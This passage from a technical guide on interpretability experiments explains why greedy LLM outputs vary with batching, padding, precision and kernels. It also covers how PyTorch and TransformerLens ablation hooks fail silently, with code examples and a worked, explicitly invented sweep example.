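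Horace He objects that a language model's forward pass (the computation from input tokens to logits) normally contains no atomic adds, so an engine that receives exactly the same set of requests will produce exactly the same output. On a public server, the set is never the same because the engine groups each prompt with whatever else arrives at that moment. The sender cannot see the other prompts, so the output appears random.

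The evidence favours He's account, at least for the engine he tested. When he replaced the standard kernels with batch-invariant ones, 1,000 greedy completions of one prompt came out identical. If random thread timing caused the differences, some should have remained. The experiments by Yuan and colleagues can't show which account is right, because they compare set-ups that differ in GPU type, number of GPUs or batch size rather than repeated runs of one. Both sides agree that rounding is the underlying cause. He's account is more encouraging for a team with its own machine, because the team can control its batches but not the timing of threads.

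### How often the text changes

In the best-known measurement, from the same post, Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, with 1,000 tokens per reply. The model produced 80 distinct completions, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 replies matched for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, 992 replies gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Most of the variety therefore arose later, at points where the top candidate tokens were nearly tied.

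The figure of 80 comes from one prompt on one very large model, Qwen3-235B, whose design may have increased the variation. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many sub-networks, so a rounding error could also change which sub-networks a token reaches. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran one fixed prompt in five different batch contexts. In repeated trials, Qwen3-8B, which has no such routing, gave the same completion in all five, while the mixture-of-experts model gpt-oss-20b gave 3.8 distinct completions on average. In an earlier trial, Qwen3-8B's reply in a batch of eight had diverged at token 58, but this did not recur. An 8-billion-parameter model like the one in the running example may be less sensitive than the figure of 80 suggests, though one prompt is not enough to establish a rate.

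Identical prompts can also produce different outputs within a single run. Prejzner (2026), in *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, tested three models at six quantization levels on tool-calling tasks, mostly with requests in Polish. Ten pairs of tasks had the same prompt, tools and step limit and differed only in the grading rule, so greedy decoding should have produced the same text for both tasks in a pair. It did so in 100 of 180 cases. In 43 of the other 80, the outputs already differed at the first step.

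Before the study, Prejzner tested for determinism by running one simple task on two loads of the model. The outputs were identical, but the check was too narrow to reveal the mismatches. A later rerun of 80 other task attempts reproduced all of them exactly, despite a different graphics driver and a different version of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for computing on GPUs. The mismatches may therefore depend on where in the run a prompt comes, rather than on chance. Prejzner does not identify the mechanism, but one candidate is prefix caching, in which the engine reuses keys and values that it stored for the beginning of an earlier prompt. When Verma switched prefix caching on, between 34% and 47% of replies to maths problems changed.

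### Padding

Prompts in a batch often differ in length, and many programs pad the shorter ones with dummy tokens to make the lengths equal. For text generation, the padding usually goes on the left so that every prompt ends at the same position. The model gives the dummy tokens no attention weight, and mathematically they have no effect. But they shift the real tokens relative to the blocks in which the GPU sums values, which could plausibly change the rounding error. The amount of padding depends on the longest prompt in the batch, so regrouping the prompts can change it.

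Xiao (2026), in *Wrong Design Intent Is Worse Than Never Conditioning*, compared greedy outputs in batches of 8 and batches of 32 from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that completes computer-aided design programs. The outputs matched byte for byte on only 78% of prompts. When the prompts were exactly equal in length and so needed no padding, all 32 outputs matched.

That control points to padding rather than batch size as the main cause, which seems to conflict with Thinking Machines Lab's account. The two are probably compatible, because the kernels may have used the same order of addition at both batch sizes, or the differences may have been too small to flip a token. The control also used only 32 prompts. Even if they were independent, a perfect match would be consistent with a true disagreement rate of up to about 9%. Xiao also notes that the control used a different model and less varied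 prompts, and so treats it as evidence of a mechanism, not a measure of its size.

### Precision, hardware and software

In the most systematic comparison, Yuan and colleagues ran four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in 12 set-ups, combining two types of NVIDIA GPU (L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. They repeated this in BF16, FP16 and FP32, always with greedy decoding. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model that writes long working before it answers, the 12 replies differed on more than 90% of the 500 maths problems in MATH500, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

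The effect on accuracy was much smaller. The table gives the standard deviation of each model's MATH500 score across the 12 set-ups, in percentage points.

| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 1.59 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

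The paper's most striking result, a spread of 9 points for the Qwen-based reasoning model, comes from a competition set of only 30 problems, where each answer is worth 3.3 points. The two ordinary chat models are a better guide for a study of short replies. Their MATH500 scores varied by just under a point in BF16. If a team ran its baseline and its ablation in two set-ups chosen at random, and each score had a standard deviation of 0.94 points, the difference between them would have a standard deviation of about 1.3 points from the change of set-up alone.

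Changing the number format itself has a larger effect on the text. Du and colleagues compared BF16 with FP16 on the same hardware for six models of up to 7 billion parameters, and between 49% and 100% of prompts gave different replies. Forcing deterministic algorithms in PyTorch, the library that most such experiments use, made repeated runs identical within each format but did not make the replies match between formats.

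The software for a single operation can matter as much. Verma kept the model, prompts and engine fixed and changed only the attention backend, the library of kernels that computes attention. On 256 school maths problems, this changed 55% of Qwen3-8B's replies, 39% of Llama-3.1-8B's and 43% of Mistral-7B's. Reruns of Qwen3-8B on the same backend differed in under 1% of replies, and those differences may have arisen because the engine grouped the prompts differently.

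Restarting the program can introduce further differences, for example when a library times several kernels at start-up and keeps the fastest. Shepard (2026), in *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, describes the study's BF16 decoding as fully deterministic and replicates results on new questions instead of by rerunning the same ones, but still reports measured instrument noise.

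Some differences between launches come from the order in which a program processes its data, not from rounding. Aamir and Bin Adil's thresholds shifted by up to 0.02 despite a fixed seed because their analysis looped over an unordered set of questions. Python can order such a set differently each time the program starts, so the same random numbers can be assigned to different questions. Sorting the questions before the loop prevents this.

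### From changed text to changed labels

A reply can change its wording and still give the same answer, so the share of replies that change overstates the risk to a study that scores answers. Verma tested this for prefix caching on five sets of 200 maths problems. With caching on, 47% of Qwen3-8B's replies changed, but accuracy fell by 0.1 percentage points on average. The 1.5% of answers that went from right to wrong were nearly offset by the roughly 1.4% that went from wrong to right.

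Changing precision can alter more of the outcomes. Du and colleagues report that 82% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies changed between BF16 and FP16, and that on school maths problems the answers to 19% of prompts switched between right and wrong. On a coding benchmark, the model's text matched across the two precisions on only 26% of problems, but the pass-or-fail result matched on 98%.

Aamir and Bin Adil found that half precision changed about one episode label in ten. This is the figure closest to the running example, because their labels also record whether a model gave way. At the same rate, the labels of about 20 of the 200 replies in the running example would change, and the comparison between the baseline and the fitted direction depends entirely on the 34 questions where the two conditions disagree.

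### Noise and bias in an ablation comparison

If both conditions run under the same settings, numerical flips will generally add discordant questions in both directions, which widens the interval without systematically moving the estimate. Suppose that ten of the 34 discordant questions are such flips, five each way. Without them, the split would be 17 to 7 instead of 22 to 12. The estimate would still be −5 points, but its standard error would fall from 2.9 to 2.4 points and the interval would run from −9.8 to −0.2. Numerical noise would then be the reason that the original interval includes zero. The paired analysis accounts for this noise correctly because it already counts the flips among the discordant questions.

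If settings differ between the baseline and the ablation, the analysis can't separate their effect from the ablation's. Suppose the baseline runs in batches of 8 and the ablation in batches of 32, and this alone makes the model abandon four more answers under ablation, which shifts the estimate by 2 points. Adding questions would shrink the standard error but not the 2-point error, so the team would become more confident in a wrong number. A sweep can introduce this problem unintentionally if the program lowers the batch size or moves to another GPU after a memory failure.

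Padding can also differ between experimental conditions. Xiao compared models that received a short header with models that received none, so the amount of padding differed even though the batch size was always 8. To see how much this could matter, Xiao changed the batch size on 64 samples. Two scores changed, and the average moved by at most 0.0234 on a 0-to-1 scale, in no consistent direction. This is reassuring, but a shift of that size is not negligible when the smaller of the study's two main effects was 0.058.

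Every condition in an ablation sweep uses the same prompts, so if the team keeps their order and the batch size fixed, each prompt gets the same padding in every condition. During generation, however, an ablation can make replies shorter or longer, and an engine that replaces finished replies with waiting prompts will then form different batches in each condition. The attention backend can also differ between conditions if a hook works only with one backend and the team leaves the baseline on another. Running the baseline with a no-op hook, which leaves every activation unchanged, keeps the baseline and ablated runs on the same code path.

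The random controls also help, because any ablation, even of an irrelevant direction, disturbs the logits and will change the top token in some near-ties. This may be why removing a random direction rewords so many replies. If a fitted direction changes no more labels than a random one, the result is not evidence of anything beyond this general fragility. To measure the purely numerical part, the team could rerun its baseline at a different batch size and count the labels that change.

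### Removing the differences

Running everything in FP32 removes most of the variation, but Yuan and colleagues estimate that it doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. The weights of an 8-billion-parameter model would grow from about 16 to 32 gigabytes. Yuan and colleagues' compromise, LayerCast, stores the weights in BF16 and converts each one to FP32 just before use. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of replies diverged.

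Du and colleagues tried a lighter fix that recomputes only the final logits in FP32, and only when the top two are less than 0.001 apart. On one type of GPU, it raised the share of prompts with identical BF16 and FP16 replies by 22 to 36 percentage points and added less than 4% to the running time. The benefit disappeared at batch sizes of 8 and above, so the fix is unsuitable for most sweeps.

Batch-invariant kernels instead accept the rounding errors and make them the same in every batch. For normalisation, the kernel keeps each vector on one core, even if this leaves other cores idle. For matrix multiplication, it uses one tile size and one instruction for every batch, which made it about 20% slower than NVIDIA's standard library in Thinking Machines Lab's test. For attention, it splits the sum over earlier tokens into pieces of a fixed size, rather than into a fixed number of pieces.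 A sum over 1,000 tokens always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however busy the GPU is.

Deterministic kernels slow the whole system more than the matrix figure suggests. Thinking Machines Lab timed Qwen3-8B on one GPU generating 1,000 sequences of roughly 100 tokens. The inference engine vLLM took 26 seconds with its default kernels and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. An improved attention kernel cut that to 42 seconds, about 1.6 times the default. The lab attributes much of the slowdown to attention code not yet optimised for this use. At that ratio, a ten-hour sweep would take about sixteen hours.

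Batch invariance also does not make results agree across GPU types or software versions, so a team that changes machines halfway through still has a mismatch. Thinking Machines Lab says little about runs on several GPUs, only that the same principles apply and that one NVIDIA method of adding across GPUs is deterministic on recent hardware. Even a deterministic method could give different results on two GPUs than on four, because the number of GPUs determines how the system divides each sum. Yuan and colleagues found that token probabilities tended to vary more with four GPUs than with two. An 8-billion-parameter model fits on one large GPU, and running it there avoids the problem.

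For a sweep on a private machine, fixed batches make the output repeatable without special kernels, provided that the engine forms the same batches each time. Xiao treated the batch size as part of the experiment, set it to 8 for every arm, kept the samples in the same order and allowed no changes once a run had begun. Processing one prompt at a time removes all padding and the influence of other prompts, but it is slow.

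It is less clear whether batch-invariant modes work with ablation hooks. The published demonstration replaces the kernels for PyTorch's standard operations but leaves the model's modules in place, so hooks on those modules should in principle still run. Thinking Machines Lab reports no test of this. A hook can also add its own arithmetic. Projecting out a direction requires the dot product x·d, which is a sum over thousands of entries. Unless the hook also computes that sum in a fixed order, the ablated conditions could lose batch invariance while the baseline keeps it.

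## How hooks are installed, and how they fail without an error

If a hook never runs, or runs and changes nothing, the "ablated" model is the intact model, and greedy decoding returns the baseline replies. If the hook stays on the model after its condition ends, it ablates the next condition as well. PyTorch raises no error in either case, because it allows hooks that change nothing and models with several hooks.

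### What happens when PyTorch calls a module

PyTorch builds a model out of modules, which are objects that hold weights and a function called `forward` that uses them. Modules can contain other modules. A transformer layer is a module, and so are its attention part and the matrix W_O inside that. Programs normally run a module by calling it like a function, as in `layer(x)`. This starts `__call__`, a wrapper around `forward`, and the wrapper runs the hooks. *PyTorch hooks Part 2*, a guide on the PyTorch developers' forum, gives the order of events, and the source code of PyTorch confirms it. Without the parts that deal with gradients, the wrapper does this:

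```python
for hook in pre_hooks:
    new = hook(module, inputs)
    if new is not None:
        inputs = new
output = module.forward(*inputs)
for hook in forward_hooks:
    new = hook(module, inputs, output)
    if new is not None:
        output = new
return output
```

Suppose a module doubles its input. Given 3, it returns 6 without hooks, 10 with a pre-hook that returns 5, and 0 with a forward hook that returns 0. A hook with no return statement returns `None`, so `output` still refers to the same object.

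Hooks of the same kind run in the order the program registered them, and each receives the values left by the previous one. If one hook sets an activation to 0 and the next adds 1, later layers receive 1, but in the opposite order they receive 0. The option `prepend=True` places a new hook ahead of the module's existing ones. PyTorch also allows global hooks, which apply to every module and run before a module's own hooks, according to PyTorch's *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook*.

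A forward hook runs after `forward` finishes, so it cannot affect what `forward` has already computed. In the forum thread *How do I set the order of pytorch hooks?*, a user zeroed part of an attention module's output with one hook and read the module's attention weights with a later one. The user expected the weights to reflect the ablation, but the module had computed both the output and the weights before either hook ran.

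Calling `layer.forward(x)` instead of `layer(x)` bypasses the wrapper, so that layer's hooks do not run. The TransformerLens reference page *transformer_lens.hook_points* includes PyTorch's standard warning that a direct call "silently ignores" them. A direct call skips only the called module's own hooks. Calling `model.forward(x)` skips hooks on the whole model, but hooks on its layers still run because the model's `forward` calls the layers normally.

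### A hook stays until something removes it

Registering a hook stores the function in a dictionary on the module and returns a handle whose `remove()` method deletes that entry. Until it is removed, the hook runs on every call to the module, from any part of the program. Reloading the original weights into the same model object doesn't remove the hook, because PyTorch's list of saved weights doesn't include hooks.

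PyTorch hooks stay on a model until they are removed, which TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedRootModule module* calls their main "footgun". In its example, a researcher finds a bug in a hook and adds a corrected version to the model without removing the broken one, so both run.

The most basic way to manage a hook is by hand:

```python
handle = o_proj.register_forward_pre_hook(zero_heads)
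generate(prompts)
handle.remove()
```

`o_proj` is the Hugging Face Transformers name for W_O in Llama-style models. If `generate` raises an exception, Python never reaches the last line, and PyTorch does not remove the hook itself. (The option `always_call=True` makes a forward hook run even when the module fails, but does not remove it.) This is harmless if the exception ends the program, because the model disappears with it. But if the program catches the exception and moves on to the next condition, or the researcher is working in a notebook that keeps the model in memory, the leftover hook can affect later runs.

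A context manager ties the hook to a block of code. Python runs its exit step whenever the block ends, including when an exception ends it. PyTorch's handles already work this way:

```python
with o_proj.register_forward_pre_hook(zero_heads):
    generate(prompts)
```

The fast.ai library's *Model hooks* explains that the library offers context managers so that hooks are removed even if a bug interrupts the code. A team that writes its own context manager with Python's `contextmanager` decorator has to put the removal in a `finally` clause, or an exception will skip it.

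TransformerLens has a context manager, `model.hooks(...)`, and a function, `run_with_hooks`, that installs hooks for one forward pass and then removes them. It also has `add_hook`, which leaves removal to the user. The tutorial *how to transformer mechanistic interpretability in 50 lines* tells readers always to follow `add_hook` with `reset_hooks()`. Setting `reset_hooks_end=False` disables the automatic removal, and a hook added with `is_permanent=True` survives an ordinary reset.

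TransformerLens's reference page is inconsistent about which hooks this clean-up removes. It describes `hooks()` as removing the hooks that it added, but `run_with_hooks` as removing "all hooks". The difference matters if someone has added a hook by hand and expects the next `run_with_hooks` call to clear it. The library's design suggests that the narrower description is right for both. Each TransformerLens handle records the level of the context manager that created it, and the removal function accepts a level as an argument, which would be unnecessary if every clean-up removed all hooks. The page also doesn't describe what `run_with_hooks` does after an exception. If it opens a `hooks()` block internally, as their shared arguments suggest, it should clean up then too. A sweep that calls `reset_hooks()` before each condition doesn't need to depend on either answer, as long as it has no permanent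 hooks.

### Editing a tensor and rebinding its name

A PyTorch forward hook that edits the activation in place, with a line such as `value[:] = donor`, affects later layers even if it does not return the activation. According to PyTorch's source code, when a hook returns `None`, the wrapper keeps the object it already had, which is the tensor the hook just edited. TransformerLens hooks are ordinary PyTorch forward hooks underneath, so the same applies to them, although at least one TransformerLens user has reported that such a hook has no effect.

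The documentation makes it easy to miss that a hook can change an activation and still return `None`. The TransformerLens guide says that returning `None` leaves the activation unchanged, which is true only if the hook has not already edited it in place. An older edition of the PyTorch page on global hooks warns that editing the *input* in place has no effect on `forward`, because `forward` has already run, but this warning does not apply to the output.

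An edit that really does disappear is one that creates a new tensor and gives it the old name:

```python
def edits(module, inputs, output):
    output -= shift            # changes the tensor itself: takes effect

def rebinds(module, inputs, output):
    output = output - shift    # makes a new tensor, then drops it: no effect
```

In the second function, the subtraction creates a new tensor and assigns it to the local name `output`. The function never returns that tensor, so the wrapper still uses the original. Adding `return output` fixes the second function and is harmless in the first.

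Copies can cause the same problem less visibly. Suppose `z` holds the outputs of 32 heads and a hook should zero heads 3 and 7:

```python
part = z[:, :, [3, 7], :]      # a list of indices makes a copy
part.zero_()                   # zeroes only the copy

z[:, :, [3, 7], :] = 0         # zeroes the original
```

An in-place edit can also change the activation for other code that uses the same tensor. A TransformerLens hook point, for example, returns its input unchanged, so its input and output are the same tensor. A common problem occurs when one hook stores `output` for later comparison and the next edits it in place. The stored "before" value changes too, and the comparison shows no difference. Storing `output.clone()` prevents this, but `output.detach()` does not, because its result shares memory with the original. The safest hook therefore clones the activation, edits the clone and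 returns it.

### Hooks that change nothing

A name filter can match no modules at all. TransformerLens accepts a function that decides, for each hook point, whether to attach the hook there. The team in the running example might use one to remove the fitted direction at every layer:

```python
at_layer_end = lambda name: name.endswith("hook_resid_post")
with model.hooks(fwd_hooks=[(at_layer_end, remove_direction)]):
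    generate(prompts)
```

The filter works with TransformerLens's older model class, HookedTransformer, where the residual stream after layer 5 is named `blocks.5.hook_resid_post`. In the newer default, TransformerBridge, the name is `blocks.5.hook_out`, so the filter returns `False` for every name, the program installs no hooks, and the "fitted direction" condition repeats the baseline. TransformerLens has a compatibility mode that restores the old names. Searching for modules by name in plain PyTorch carries the same risk, because a loop that finds no match finishes without an error.

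The projection itself can fail through the rebinding mistake:

```python
def remove_direction(x, hook):
    x = x - (x @ d).unsqueeze(-1) * d
```

The formula is correct, but the function does not return `x`.

Some modules return several values in a tuple, and a hook can edit one that nothing uses afterwards. The attention module in many Hugging Face models returns its output together with its attention weights. To stop a layer from moving information between positions, someone might write:

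```python
def no_attention(module, inputs, output):
    hidden, weights = output
    return hidden, weights * 0
```

By this point the module has already used the weights to compute `hidden`. The zeros change only the copy that the model returns. A researcher who checks the ablation by printing the attention weights will see zeros and may conclude that it worked.

Taking the first element can also be wrong. `output[0]` selects the hidden states if the module returns a tuple, but it selects the first prompt in the batch if the module returns a single tensor. In the second case, a hook that runs `output[0][:] = 0` ablates only that prompt. With a batch size of 32, the 200 questions form seven batches, so the hook affects only seven questions and the result looks like a weak ablation.

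A hook can also miss keyword arguments. By default, PyTorch passes hooks only the positional arguments. If a model calls its attention module as `attn(hidden_states=h)`, a pre-hook receives an empty tuple. Code that reads `inputs[0]` will then crash, but code that loops over the inputs to edit them will do nothing and raise no error. Registering the pre-hook with `with_kwargs=True` gives it the keyword arguments as well.

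### Hooks that change the wrong thing

Hooks created in a loop can all end up using the loop's last value:

```python
for layer, head in chosen_heads:
    def zero_head(module, inputs):
        z = inputs[0].clone()
        z[..., head*128:(head+1)*128] = 0
        return (z,)
    o_proj = model.model.layers[layer].self_attn.o_proj
    o_proj.register_forward_pre_hook(zero_head)
```

Python reads `layer` when it registers each hook, so each hook goes to the right layer. It reads `head` only when the hook runs, after the loop has finished. If the last of the ten chosen heads is head 7 in layer 20, every hook zeroes head 7 of its own layer. This disables a nearly arbitrary set of heads, so the condition will probably resemble the random control. The same mistake with `layer` can make every mean-ablation hook insert the averages from the last layer in the loop. If each hook runs at every layer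 and uses `layer` to choose which one to edit, all the hooks will edit that last layer.

The forum user who asked about hook order avoided this mistake by building each hook inside another function, `create_ablation_hook(head_num)`, which fixes the head number when the loop calls it. Writing `def zero_head(module, inputs, head=head)` also works.

However, the user's code appears to have a different fault. It splits the output of `self_attn` into equal blocks, one per head, and zeroes one of them. In Llama-style Hugging Face models, that output comes after W_O has mixed the heads together, so no block corresponds to a head. The shapes fit, so the hook runs and changes the model's output, but the experiment does not measure the effect of removing a single head. The pre-hook in the loop above avoids this by acting on the input to `o_proj`, where each head still has its own 128 entries.

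A program can also install the same hook twice, for example when someone reruns a notebook cell. PyTorch stores each registration under a new identifier and doesn't check whether the function is already there. The second copy changes nothing if the hook zeroes an activation, replaces it with a fixed average, or projects out a direction d of length 1. If d has length L, each pass multiplies the component along d by 1 − L², so with L = 1.1, one pass leaves −0.21 of the component and two leave about 0.04. The second copy also changes the result if the hook adds a vector or scales an activation. Two copies add the vector twice, and two copies of a hook that halves an activation leave a quarter of it.

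A duplicate hook that is harmless at first can cause trouble later if the program assigns both handles to the same variable. The second handle overwrites the first, so calling `handle.remove()` removes only the second hook. The first stays on the model, and the program has no handle to remove it.

### Compiled and fused code

PyTorch's `torch.compile` speeds up a model by translating its Python code into an optimised program, usually the first time the model runs. Early versions left hooks out of the translation. Constable (2023), in *PyTorch 2.0 NNModule Support*, explains that `torch.compile` now includes the hooks present at compilation, but by default doesn't detect hooks added or removed afterwards. Checking for changes would slow every run. The commit message for PyTorch's *Skip nnmodule hook guards by default* acknowledges that skipping this check leaves "silent correctness issues"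 if users change their hooks later, and that PyTorch could not yet warn about a hook registered or removed after compilation.

An ablation sweep changes hooks between conditions. If the baseline runs first, the compiled model contains no hooks, and every later condition can reproduce the baseline. If an ablation runs first, the compiled model can apply that ablation in every later condition. PyTorch may also recompile when the input shape changes, and the new version would include whichever hooks are installed then. In the running example, the last eight questions form a smaller batch, so they could run under a different ablation from the other 192. Setting `skip_nnmodule_hook_guards=False` makes PyTorch recompile when hooks change, but it somewhat slows execution, and leaving the model uncompiled is simpler.

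Fused code is a hand-written shortcut that computes several steps in one operation without calling the modules in between. In *`register_forward_hook` doesn't work for NestedTensor*, a forum user attached a hook to the attention module of PyTorch's `TransformerEncoderLayer`, and it recorded nothing. The hook failed only in evaluation mode with gradients off, because that combination activated a fast path that bypassed the attention module. The user spent almost six hours finding the cause. Most large language models do not use this layer, but ablation experiments normally run in evaluation mode without gradients, where such a shortcut can operate.

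### A leftover hook in the running example

Suppose the team's program runs all five repeats of one condition before starting the next. Late in the "chosen heads, zero" condition, the GPU runs out of memory. The program catches the exception, logs it and starts the next condition without calling `handle.remove()`, so the ten chosen heads stay at zero for the rest of the sweep.

The table compares invented results from this sweep and a clean one. It shows the number of questions, out of 200, on which the model abandons its answer, excluding any replies lost in the memory failure.

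| Condition | Hooks on the model | Clean sweep | Leftover hook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | 40 | 40 |
| Chosen heads, zero | Chosen heads to zero | 24 | 24 |
| Chosen heads, mean | Chosen heads to zero, then to mean | 28 | 28 |
| Random heads, zero | Chosen and random heads to zero | 39 | 24 |
| Fitted direction | Chosen heads to zero, and projection | 30 | 19 |
| Random direction | Chosen heads to zero, and random projection | 41 | 25 |

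The leftover zero-ablation hooks don't affect the mean condition if the team computed the averages beforehand, because the mean-ablation hooks run later and overwrite the same ten heads. If the program instead computes the averages while the leftover hooks are still installed, from the values that W_O receives, it will record zeros, and mean ablation will repeat zero ablation.

The leftover hook does the most damage to the conclusions by corrupting the random-heads control. In the clean sweep, zeroing the chosen heads prevents 16 abandonments and zeroing random heads prevents one, which is good evidence that the chosen heads matter. With the leftover hook, both conditions prevent 16. The team would reasonably conclude that disabling any ten heads has this effect, and would discard a real finding.

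The fitted direction has the opposite problem, with an apparent effect of 21 questions instead of 10. Comparing it with the random direction, which was run with the same leftover hook, does not correct the error. The difference between the two is 11 questions in the clean sweep but 6 in the contaminated one, because the zeroed heads already prevent some of the abandonments that the projection would have prevented.

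The five repeats don't reveal the error, because each affected condition has the same hooks every time. If the program had run all six conditions before starting the second repeat, a hook left over from the first pass would have lowered the second baseline from 40 to 24, and the mismatch would have been obvious.

### Faults that repeat, and the patterns they leave

Most of these faults follow from the code and settings, so they give the same wrong result on every run and usually in any order of conditions. These include a filter that matches nothing, a missing return statement, a wrong tuple element, a loop variable captured late and a fused path. Leftover hooks, duplicate hooks and stale compiled models also depend on what the program did earlier. They recur if a fresh process repeats the same steps and hits the same exceptions, but they can disappear when someone runs the suspect condition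 alone, which makes them harder to track down.

Comparing conditions is more informative than comparing repeats:

| Visible pattern | Likely causes |
|---|---|
| An ablated condition equals the baseline | The filter matched nothing; the hook did not return its new tensor; it edited an unused tuple element; compiled or fused code bypassed it |
| Condition k equals condition k−1 | The old hook stayed and the new one had no effect; the program computed averages while a zeroing hook was in place |
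| All conditions are equal, including the baseline | No hook ever acted; the model compiled once and kept its first set of hooks |
| All ablations are equal but differ from the baseline | Every condition used the same hook or the same late-captured variable; a leftover hook overwrites whatever the others do |
| Effects grow with run order | Each condition leaves its hook behind; a hook that adds or scales accumulates copies; in-place edits alter a stored replacement tensor |
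| Random controls do as much damage as the target | A hook from the target condition is still on the model |
| Only the first prompt in each batch changes | The hook took `output[0]` from a single tensor |

None of these patterns proves a fault. Random heads may really matter as much as the chosen ones, and two ablations can produce the same score from different replies. Identical text on every prompt is much stronger evidence of a fault than identical scores. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, removing even a random direction reworded most completions, so it would be very surprising if an ablation of similar strength left all 200 replies unchanged. Identical greedy text is less conclusive for a weaker ablation, such as zeroing a single head, because the logits can change without changing which token ranks highest.

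## Hooks during text generation

A hook that works on a single forward pass can fail during text generation. Generation takes many passes, most of which process only one token per prompt, and the effects of an early edit can last after the hook is removed.

### Prefill and decode

Suppose a prompt has five tokens, at positions 0 to 4, and the team asks for three more. The first pass, prefill, processes the whole prompt. Each attention layer stores the prompt's keys and values in the KV cache, and the logits at position 4 determine the first new token. The engine then runs a decode pass on that token alone. Each head compares the token's query with the stored keys, so the engine does not need to reprocess the prompt.

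In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where each residual-stream vector has 4,096 entries, a hook on the residual stream receives these tensors:

| Pass | Shape (batch, positions, entries) | Positions the hook can edit | Position of the token produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 1 × 5 × 4,096 | 0 to 4 | 5 |
| First decode | 1 × 1 × 4,096 | 5 | 6 |
| Second decode | 1 × 1 × 4,096 | 6 | 7 |

The last new token never goes through the model, so no hook can edit its activations. A hook installed after prefill cannot change the first new token, because prefill has already produced it.

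The TransformerLens reference page *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer* lists the cache as the default for `generate`. With `use_past_kv_cache=False`, the three passes contain five, six and seven positions, and a hook edits the prompt again in each pass. `generate` samples at temperature 1 by default, so a greedy sweep requires `do_sample=False`.

### Edits that outlast the hook

Suppose a hook changes the output of layer 10 during prefill. Layer 11 and the layers above it then compute their keys and values from changed inputs and store them in the cache. Removing the hook before the first decode pass leaves those entries in place, and every new token can attend to them. Say a head in layer 15 gives position 2 a weight of 0.5, and one entry of the value vector there is 6 in the intact model but 0 after the edit. Position 2 then contributes 0 instead of 3 to that entry of the head's output,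 even though the hook is gone.

Layers 0 to 10 keep their original keys and values because these were computed before the hook ran. An edit after the last layer doesn't change the keys and values cached on that pass, but it can change the next token, which is the model's input on the following pass.

Text generated under a hook can carry most of an intervention's effect into a later stage that runs without the hook. *FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) steered a vision-language model that assesses earthquake damage in two stages. The model first describes photographs of a building, then grades the building's safety. Adding a direction associated with fear in both stages raised the share of unsafe buildings that the model flagged from 27.0% to 75.7%. Adding it only in the first stage recovered 94.4% of the effect, although the second stage ran without the hook on a newly assembled prompt. The test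 set had only 65 buildings, so the exact percentage is uncertain.

Prefix caching could carry an edit into another condition, because every condition in a sweep uses the same prompts. If the engine matches stored entries by their tokens alone, a baseline run after an ablation will reuse ablated keys and values. If the baseline runs first, the engine will skip most of the prompt during the ablation, and the hook will act only on the remainder. The team should turn prefix caching off or clear the cache between conditions.

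### Position indices

Code that selects a position in the prompt can do something quite different during decode:

| Line in the hook | During prefill | During each decode pass |
|---|---|---|
| `x[:, 3] = 0` | Edits position 3 | Raises an index error |
| `x[:, 3:4] = 0` | Edits position 3 | Edits nothing |
| `x[:, 0:3] = 0` | Edits positions 0 to 2 | Edits the new token |
| `x[:, -1] = 0` | Edits position 4 | Edits the new token |

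The index error is the safest of these failures because it stops the run. The last two lines raise no error and extend an ablation of a few prompt tokens to almost the whole reply.

Mean ablation can fail in a similar way if it uses a separate average for each position. Code that slices the stored averages with `mean[:x.shape[1]]` works during prefill, but during decode it inserts the average for position 0 at every new token. That average is likely to be a poor substitute because heads often use the first position as a resting place, according to TransformerLens. Zeroing a head or projecting out a direction at every position avoids the problem, because neither needs a position index.

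A common safeguard is to edit only when `x.shape[1] > 1`, which assumes that any tensor longer than one token is the prompt. This fails for one-token prompts. It also fails when an engine splits a long prompt over several passes and the code assumes that each pass starts at position 0. Zhou instead used a phase tracker that distinguishes prefill from decode, so the experimenter can apply an intervention to the prompt, the reply or both.

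Left padding adds another offset. If a batch contains a five-token prompt and a three-token prompt, the shorter one has two dummy tokens in front, and its real tokens occupy columns 2 to 4. The line `x[:, 1] = 0` edits the second token of the longer prompt but only a dummy token of the shorter one, so the shorter prompt is effectively not ablated. The line `x[:, 3] = 0` edits the fourth token of the longer prompt and the second token of the shorter one.

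The following code handles both padding and decode:

```python
for row, pad in enumerate(pads):
    column = pad + p - start
    if 0 <= column < x.shape[1]:
        x[row, column] = 0
```

Here `p` is the token's position in its own prompt, `pad` is the number of dummy tokens before that prompt, and `start` is the number of columns already in the cache. For the second token, `p` is 1, and the code edits columns 1 and 3 during prefill. On the first decode pass, `start` is 5, both results are negative, and the code edits nothing. The code must check for negative results because Python counts negative indices from the end. Without the check, an edit meant for the last token of the longer prompt would use index 4 − 5 = −1 and change the first new token.

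Replies in a batch also end at different times. TransformerLens keeps running the whole batch until every reply has finished and discards the extra tokens. A hook that averages activations during generation will include those from the discarded tokens unless the code masks them.

### Hook duration as an experimental factor

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) varied how long a hook stayed active. The study altered activations in eight open-weight models and asked each model whether its computation had changed. In one condition, the hook stayed active while the model read the question. In the other, the program removed the hook first, so any sign of the intervention had to persist from the earlier processing.

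An active hook can distort how the model encodes the question, which may make it answer "yes" more often even if it has no information about the intervention. If the model still detects the intervention after the hook is removed, this distortion can't be the cause.

No model's yes-or-no reports reliably distinguished real interventions from sham ones. The comparison of the two durations covered two models, with only 12 and 10 complete pairs of trials in each condition. All the results were at chance, so there was no detection for a change in duration to reduce, and the comparison is very weak evidence about whether hook duration matters in other experiments.

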